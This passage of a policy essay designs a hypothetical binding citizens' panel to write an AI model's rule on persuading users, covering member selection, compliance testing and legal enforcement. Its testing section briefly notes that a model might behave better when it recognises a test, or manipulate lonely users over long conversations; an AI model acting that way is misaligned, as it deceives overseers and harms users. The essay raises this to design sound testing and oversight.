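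McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that government regulation of the content of AI constitutions raises free speech problems under the First Amendment. An American court might therefore refuse to impose the public's wording on a developer that had never agreed to it.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

The only direct evidence on AI comes from workplaces and film contracts, and it concerns the rules for deploying AI. No developer has yet given an affected public binding authority over the specification of a model it sells, so the conclusions below are inferences from other fields.

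| Condition | Does it carry over to model specifications? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A right the stronger party cannot revoke alone | Yes, perhaps with more force, because a developer can change its rules so quickly | Moderate: a consistent pattern, but in few cases |
| An outside enforcer | Yes, if the enforcer can test how a model behaves as well as read its rules | Moderate: strong examples in Washington and Germany, none for a specification |
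| Power over rules | Yes, because one rule can govern millions of conversations | Moderate: many forests and fisheries and some experiments, but little on binding power itself |
| The group's own experts and money | Yes, with funding that the developer cannot cut off | Weak to moderate: good case studies, but no test that isolates the effect |
| Access to the facts | It needs a substitute, such as a right to inspect models, because outsiders can't observe training as fishers observe a catch | Fairly strong for natural resources, untested for specifications |
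| Clear membership | It needs a substitute, such as a separate public for each rule | Fairly strong for local resources, weak for a worldwide public |
| Protection against domination from within | Yes, especially where a small group bears most of the harm | Weak: a few telling cases, and some unequal arrangements have lasted |
| Leverage from the public's cooperation, which most resource cases take for granted | It needs a substitute, such as legal rights, employees or government contracts | Weak: legal rights have worked elsewhere, while the AI versions are mostly proposals |

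## A binding process for one rule in a model specification

A rule on how far an AI model may try to persuade its users affects many people besides the users. A model might talk someone out of sending money to a swindler, or into placing another bet, breaking with his sister or staying home on election day. Ovadya and colleagues use rules on persuasion to illustrate their Democracy Levels, but they don't work out in detail how a public would make such a rule. The process described here is hypothetical, and its numbers are only reasonable starting points. It would be at L4 because it would start automatically and bind the developer.

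### Starting the process and setting the question

The process could start when the developer wants to change the persuasion rule, when two years have passed since the last decision, or when a new model turns out to be much more persuasive than the previous one. An independent tester would have to judge whether a new model is much more persuasive, since a developer could otherwise call every release a minor update. The tester could run a randomised trial in which some people discuss an issue with the model and others read a neutral text about it. For example, if the old model moved opinions 4 points further than the text did and the new model moves them 7 points further, the increase is 3 points. That would start the process if the agreed limit was an increase of 2 points.

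A petition should also be able to start the process. The number of signatures required should be fixed, so that it doesn't grow with the number of users as Facebook's turnout threshold did.

The members then need a remit, which sets out the question they must decide and the form their answer must take. A fair question would be what the model may do to change people's beliefs or behaviour, when it needs their permission, and which limits they can switch off. If the question were only how the model can persuade people responsibly, the members would have little room to answer that it sometimes shouldn't persuade people at all. An independent secretariat could write the remit after hearing from the developer and affected groups, and the members could widen it by a two-thirds vote.

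The answer has to be specific enough to train a model on. For example, the members might decide that the model may argue for a view when a user asks it to, but must never use what it knows about someone's debts, health or fears to change how they vote or spend. They might add that users can ask for firm encouragement towards their own goals, such as giving up smoking.

### Choosing the members

A citizens' panel of 100 people, selected by lottery, would give a fair picture of most of the population. It could easily miss a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose that 2% of people have a serious gambling problem and would be unusually vulnerable to a model that encouraged betting. The panel's expected number of such members is

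100 × 0.02 = 2

and the chance that it has none is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

The chance of exactly one is a further 27%, so about two panels in five would have at most one member with this experience.

A panel of 228 would reduce the chance of including nobody with a gambling problem to just under 1%, but the group would still have only 2% of the votes on average. Reserving ten of the 100 seats for them would help more. Ten people can question witnesses and disagree among themselves, and nobody has to speak for everyone with a gambling problem. They could still lose by 90 votes to ten, so a clause that mainly affects them should also need a majority in a separate vote of the reserved members.

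Giving each group a separate veto makes a draft less likely to pass. If ten groups each had an independent 90% chance of approving a draft, all ten would approve it only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Each group's veto should therefore cover only the clauses that mainly affect it, such as those on betting.

Somebody also has to decide which groups get seats. Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose in *The Last Vote* (2025) that affected groups should have formal vetoes over high-risk uses of AI, but they concede that it is unclear how to identify community representatives and establish their legitimacy. One partial solution is to let any group apply and have an independent reviewer decide, based on evidence of harm, before the panel meets. A second lottery among volunteers from the group could then fill the seats, which would be better than letting one charity appoint them all. People with a gambling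 problem might volunteer only if the secretariat kept their names private.

### Evidence and the vote

The panel would need paid time, its own experts and a budget that the developer hands over before the first meeting. The developer should still testify, because it knows the most about its model. Ovadya and colleagues' checklist for democratic systems includes evidence from the people most affected and from powerful parties whose incentives could determine whether the decision lasts.

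Trial models would probably be the most useful evidence. A developer could train a separate model on each of two or three drafts of the persuasion rule, much as Anthropic did with two constitutions in 2023. Members could then see how each model responds to someone who asks whom to vote for, or to a teenager who refuses to eat. They would notice many side effects that they would miss by only reading the drafts.

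A draft might need 60 of the 100 votes and a majority in any separate vote. If it failed, the existing rule would normally stay in force. But a developer that liked a permissive existing rule would gain from a deadlock, so it should not be able to release a more persuasive model until the panel had decided. The panel should have a deadline, perhaps 90 days.

People who work on AI safety might worry about the result. For example, a binding panel might allow the tailored political content that OpenAI refused in 2025, even after hearing about the risk of targeting. But if a developer accepts only the restrictions it agrees with, it still has authority over the rule.

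### Checking feasibility

Some decisions would be infeasible. For example, if the panel ordered the model never to change anyone's mind without permission, the model could not correct a user who had the wrong train time without asking first.

The developer could have 30 days to claim that a decision was infeasible and submit its evidence. Each side would choose one technical reviewer, and the two sides would agree on a neutral chair, much as they do for a German conciliation committee. The reviewers would have access to the model and the training records. The developer would have to prove its case, and lost revenue would not count as infeasibility. If the claim succeeded, the panel would amend the rule. The developer should not write the replacement, because it could then control the wording by winning a technical argument.

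### Training and testing the model

Developers have to turn a written rule into training material, which can change the rule's meaning. A few panel members should therefore approve the training instructions and examples. Until the retrained model is ready, the developer could add the rule to the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which is faster than retraining but less reliable.

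An independent tester would then check whether the model obeys. Suppose the panel allows it to break the rule in no more than 1% of relevant conversations. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no violations in 300 independent test conversations would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

300 tests without a violation would give the tester about 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1%. A 1% limit may be too lenient for a popular model, since it would allow up to a million violations in 100 million conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 tests without a violation. The tester would also need separate samples for different subjects, because a model that behaves well on elections may still encourage gambling.

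These calculations only apply if the tests resemble real use. A model might follow the rule in short tests but break it after weeks of conversation with a lonely user whose history it remembers. It might also behave better when it recognises a test. The tester should therefore run long conversations in the finished product and examine a random sample of real ones after removing personal details. If the model failed, the developer would have a fixed time to correct it before the enforcer could order the developer to switch off a feature or withdraw the model.

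### Appeals and revision

The sister in the opening example might believe that a chatbot had turned her brother against her, but she has no right to read his conversations. An ombudsman could examine them confidentially, with his consent or a court's permission, and tell her whether the model had broken the rule. Several similar complaints should lead to new tests, though a single complaint should not change the rule.

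Appeals against the rule itself would go to a court. The developer or an affected group could argue that the panel had exceeded its remit, ignored its procedure or violated someone's rights. The court would not consider whether it could have written a better rule.

A new panel would review the rule after two years, but the rule would stay in force until that panel replaced it. If the rule expired after two years instead, the developer would have a reason to delay the review.

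### Legal routes

Even a well-designed panel would be advisory if the developer could cancel it. The legal ways to make the panel's decision binding differ mainly in who can enforce the decision and who can revoke the panel's power.

| Route | Who could enforce the rule | Who could revoke the power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company charter | Shareholders, in court | The board and shareholders, unless a special share carries a veto | Affected people have no right of their own to sue |
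| Contract with a trust that represents the panel | The trust, in court or arbitration | Neither side alone before the contract expires | The developer has to agree to it and may not renew it |
| Collective agreement | A union or works council | Neither side alone during its term | It mainly protects employees |
| Licence condition | The authority that grants the licence | The authority or the legislature | It works only where the developer needs a licence |
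| City ordinance or ballot measure | Officials, and residents if the law lets them sue | The council or voters, or a higher level of government | A city has little power over a worldwide product |
| Regulator able to refuse deployment | The regulator, with support from the courts | The legislature | It needs a new law and a capable regulator |

A developer could sign a contract tomorrow, and the trust could sue if the developer broke it. But the developer would negotiate the terms while it still held all the power, and it could wait for the contract to expire. A collective agreement has stronger institutions behind it, but a union's bargaining strength comes from workers, not from the people a chatbot might persuade.

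A public authority could make the panel's rule a condition of a licence that the developer or its customers need. For instance, a health authority could license a medical chatbot only if it passed the persuasion tests. The rule would then apply to the deployed chatbot, and the developer could leave the general-purpose model unchanged.

A city could use its own budget in a similar way, by buying only compliant models for its schools and offices. Ballot measures can be harder to undo than ordinary laws. In California, for example, legislators generally can't repeal a statute that voters passed unless the voters agree or the statute allows it. But federal law could override a city or state rule, and an American court might object on free speech grounds if the rule dictated what a model may output.

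### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has already used its charter to give outsiders some power over the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, while AI can cause great harm to members of the public who have no contract with the company. In 2023 Anthropic therefore gave a trust a special class of shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect a growing number of directors. The trust has five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company.

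The Trust adds to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. That status lets directors pursue a public mission and the interests of affected people alongside shareholders' financial interests, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of that vote, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The company can sell more ordinary shares without reducing that percentage, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. New investors therefore can't force the directors to abandon a costly public commitment, but this arrangement doesn't oblige the directors to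 make one.

The directors have a general duty to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says they must balance shareholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", and the company's public benefit purpose. A person whom Claude had manipulated would presumably count as materially affected, but could not sue the directors for getting the balance wrong.

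The listing made it much easier for small shareholders to sue. Under section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, shareholders who want to enforce the balancing duty normally need 2% of the company. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, so 2% would cost about $30 billion. At the offer price of $83, campaigners could meet the $2 million threshold with about 24,000 shares. They would probably lose a case about one clause of Claude's constitution, because directors have wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

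The Trust could not order a change to the persuasion rule either. According to Popular AI, the Trust has no authority under the filing over strategy or day-to-day management. It can choose directors, who supervise the executives who decide how Claude behaves. Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees, and trustees now appoint one another for renewable one-year terms, so the affected public does not choose them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

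It is also hard to tell how secure the Trust's power is. In 2023, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let large supermajorities of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such provisions in the charter in force shortly before the listing, so they are presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

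The extent of the Trust's veto is also unclear. According to the 2023 account, the company must notify the Trust of certain major actions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, but on terms that Anthropic has not disclosed.

The Trust therefore protects the company's mission from investors but doesn't give the affected public binding authority. Its legal form could still be useful. Anthropic could issue another special share to a trust for the panel, and require that trust's consent before the company changed the persuasion rule. Before the listing, the charter already required the existing Trust's consent to convert its Class T share into an ordinary one, according to loops. The panel's share would need the same protection, and founders and employees would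 have to be unable to override it. As a shareholder, the panel's trust could go to court if the company ignored its rights.

### A regulator with a veto

Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general lets the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the chief executive or a delegate ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

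OpenAI's history is also a reason not to rely on formal powers alone. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. A committee that blocked a profitable model might face the same opposition, so a veto held outside the company would help.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose committees, drawn from different affected groups, that could require design changes, restrict an AI system's use or order its shutdown. Cities would run pilots for the first two years. Compulsory rules would cover high-risk uses over the next two years and medium-risk uses after that. The gradual start would give officials time to learn, but six years looks slow for a technology that changes within months. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their proposal includes only limited means of making powerful companies comply.

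For the persuasion rule, the regulator's job could be simpler. The panel would write the rule, the independent tester would test the model, and the regulator would refuse deployment if the model failed. The regulator would not need to decide how much persuasion is acceptable, so it would be less open to lobbying over the rule's content, though not over the tests. This arrangement would work much less well for a model that anyone can download, because the regulator could block its release but could not recall every copy afterwards.

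A statute that created both the panel and the regulator would be the strongest of these routes, because the developer could not revoke it and someone outside the company could enforce it. A special share or a contract would be a reasonable start, since neither requires legislation.

### Emergencies, delay and expertise

If a developer discovers that criminals are using its model to talk pensioners out of their savings, it should be able to tighten the rule immediately. The change should expire after 30 days unless a standing committee of former panel members confirms it. The developer should have no emergency power to loosen the rule.

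Even a stricter rule can do harm. For example, a hurried ban on emotional appeals might stop the model from persuading a suicidal user to call for help. Someone on the committee should therefore be available within a day, as the neutral chair was for disputes during the salmon season.

Slower development is a real drawback because people would wait longer for useful models. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones, and that using them demonstrates the values democratic countries hope to defend against authoritarian rivals. The first point is fairly convincing, since a panel could do much of its work while the developer was still training the model. The second does not help a company that loses customers to a more persuasive competitor. A rule for every developer would remove most of that disadvantage, which is another argument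 for a regulator.

Some critics would rather leave the matter to shareholders, because they think companies benefit society most by maximising profit. Ovadya and colleagues answer that this works only if companies bear the costs they impose on others. Persuasion is a clear case where they may not, since a company whose model talks lonely people into longer subscriptions profits from the harm.

Most panel members would know little about training AI models. They could decide without that knowledge whether a chatbot may exploit someone's loneliness to sell a subscription, but they would need expert help to foresee a rule's effects. For instance, they might ban flattery without realising that this could also make the model colder towards the bereaved. Trial models and the two-year review would catch some of these mistakes, though probably not all.

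### Capture, minorities and conflicting publics

Panel members who serve once and keep their names private are hard to lobby. The secretariat is an easier target because it is permanent, writes the briefing papers and helps choose the witnesses. It should publish its papers, and a minority of panel members should be able to call witnesses of their own. Ovadya and colleagues expect outside organisations to run many of these processes, much as vendors supply election systems. Such an organisation would have a reason to please whoever might hire it again, so the panel's trust, rather than the developer, should hire it.

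Another risk, specific to this subject, is that many members would probably ask a chatbot about the rule, and some would ask the model whose persuasion they were supposed to limit. The secretariat could offer several companies' models and record their answers, but it could not control what members did at home.

A majority might also approve a rule that harms an unpopular group, such as one allowing the model to talk members of a religious minority out of their faith. Reserved seats protect only groups identified in advance, so courts should be able to strike down a rule that violates basic rights, however large the majority. This would limit the panel's authority without returning any to the developer.

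Conflicts between countries are harder to resolve. A worldwide lottery for 100 seats would select about 18 people from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Many Americans would reject that panel's authority over an American company, and Indians could just as reasonably reject an American panel's authority over the chatbot they use.

A workable compromise might be a shared minimum set of restrictions, with national panels that could add more for users in their own countries. These panels should not be able to make the model promote a view, because an authoritarian government could then use the model for propaganda. But such a government might still get its panel to ban persuasion about elections and so protect itself from criticism. Other countries could refuse to recognise panels that weren't independent, but somebody would have to judge which ones were, and no obvious body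 could do this without starting a new dispute.

### Individual choice and elected governments

Adults can usually decide for themselves how to use a chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues agree, but make exceptions when that use affects other people or when users' choices differ from what they would want on reflection. They add that switching to another AI system can be difficult, especially when the current one is part of a device or service.

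Persuasion fits the exception about reflection unusually well, because the model can influence the user's decision to remove the limits. Someone who wants a strict coach should be able to have one, but they should give permission on a settings page rather than in a conversation where the model may be arguing for it.

The claim that elected governments should decide is stronger, because millions of people vote for a parliament, while a panel of 100 people is chosen by lottery. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments act slowly, that AI crosses borders, and that politicians may want to entrench their own power. These are good reasons not to rely on governments alone, but they don't show that a panel should be able to defy an elected legislature.

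The two are compatible if the legislature creates the panel, defines its powers, and can change them by passing a law in public. The panel's decisions would still bind the developer. Ministers should not be able to change a rule through private instructions, because a government has an interest in what a persuasive model tells voters.

### Decisions to leave out

Ovadya and colleagues look for burdens on outsiders who can't easily opt out, and for effects large enough to justify the cost of the process. Most of a model specification probably doesn't meet these criteria. Users can choose the tone and length of the answers they get, and engineers can choose the training method as long as the model passes the tests.

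The panel should not vote on facts. It could decide how hard the model may press a reluctant parent to vaccinate a child, but not whether the vaccine is safe. It also should not decide whether a model has wronged a particular person, which is a job for the ombudsman or a court.

The prohibitions on helping people build weapons should also stay outside the binding process. Openly discussing exactly where these limits lie could help someone get around them, and wrongly relaxing one even once might do irreversible damage. Legislators can set the limits and have people with security clearance check that developers keep to them.

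A panel convened to discuss persuasion would have no mandate to make some larger decisions that may also deserve public control. Ovadya and colleagues mention the safety thresholds for releasing more capable models, and major changes to models that many people depend on emotionally. These decisions affect different people and need different evidence, so each would require a panel with its own remit and members.
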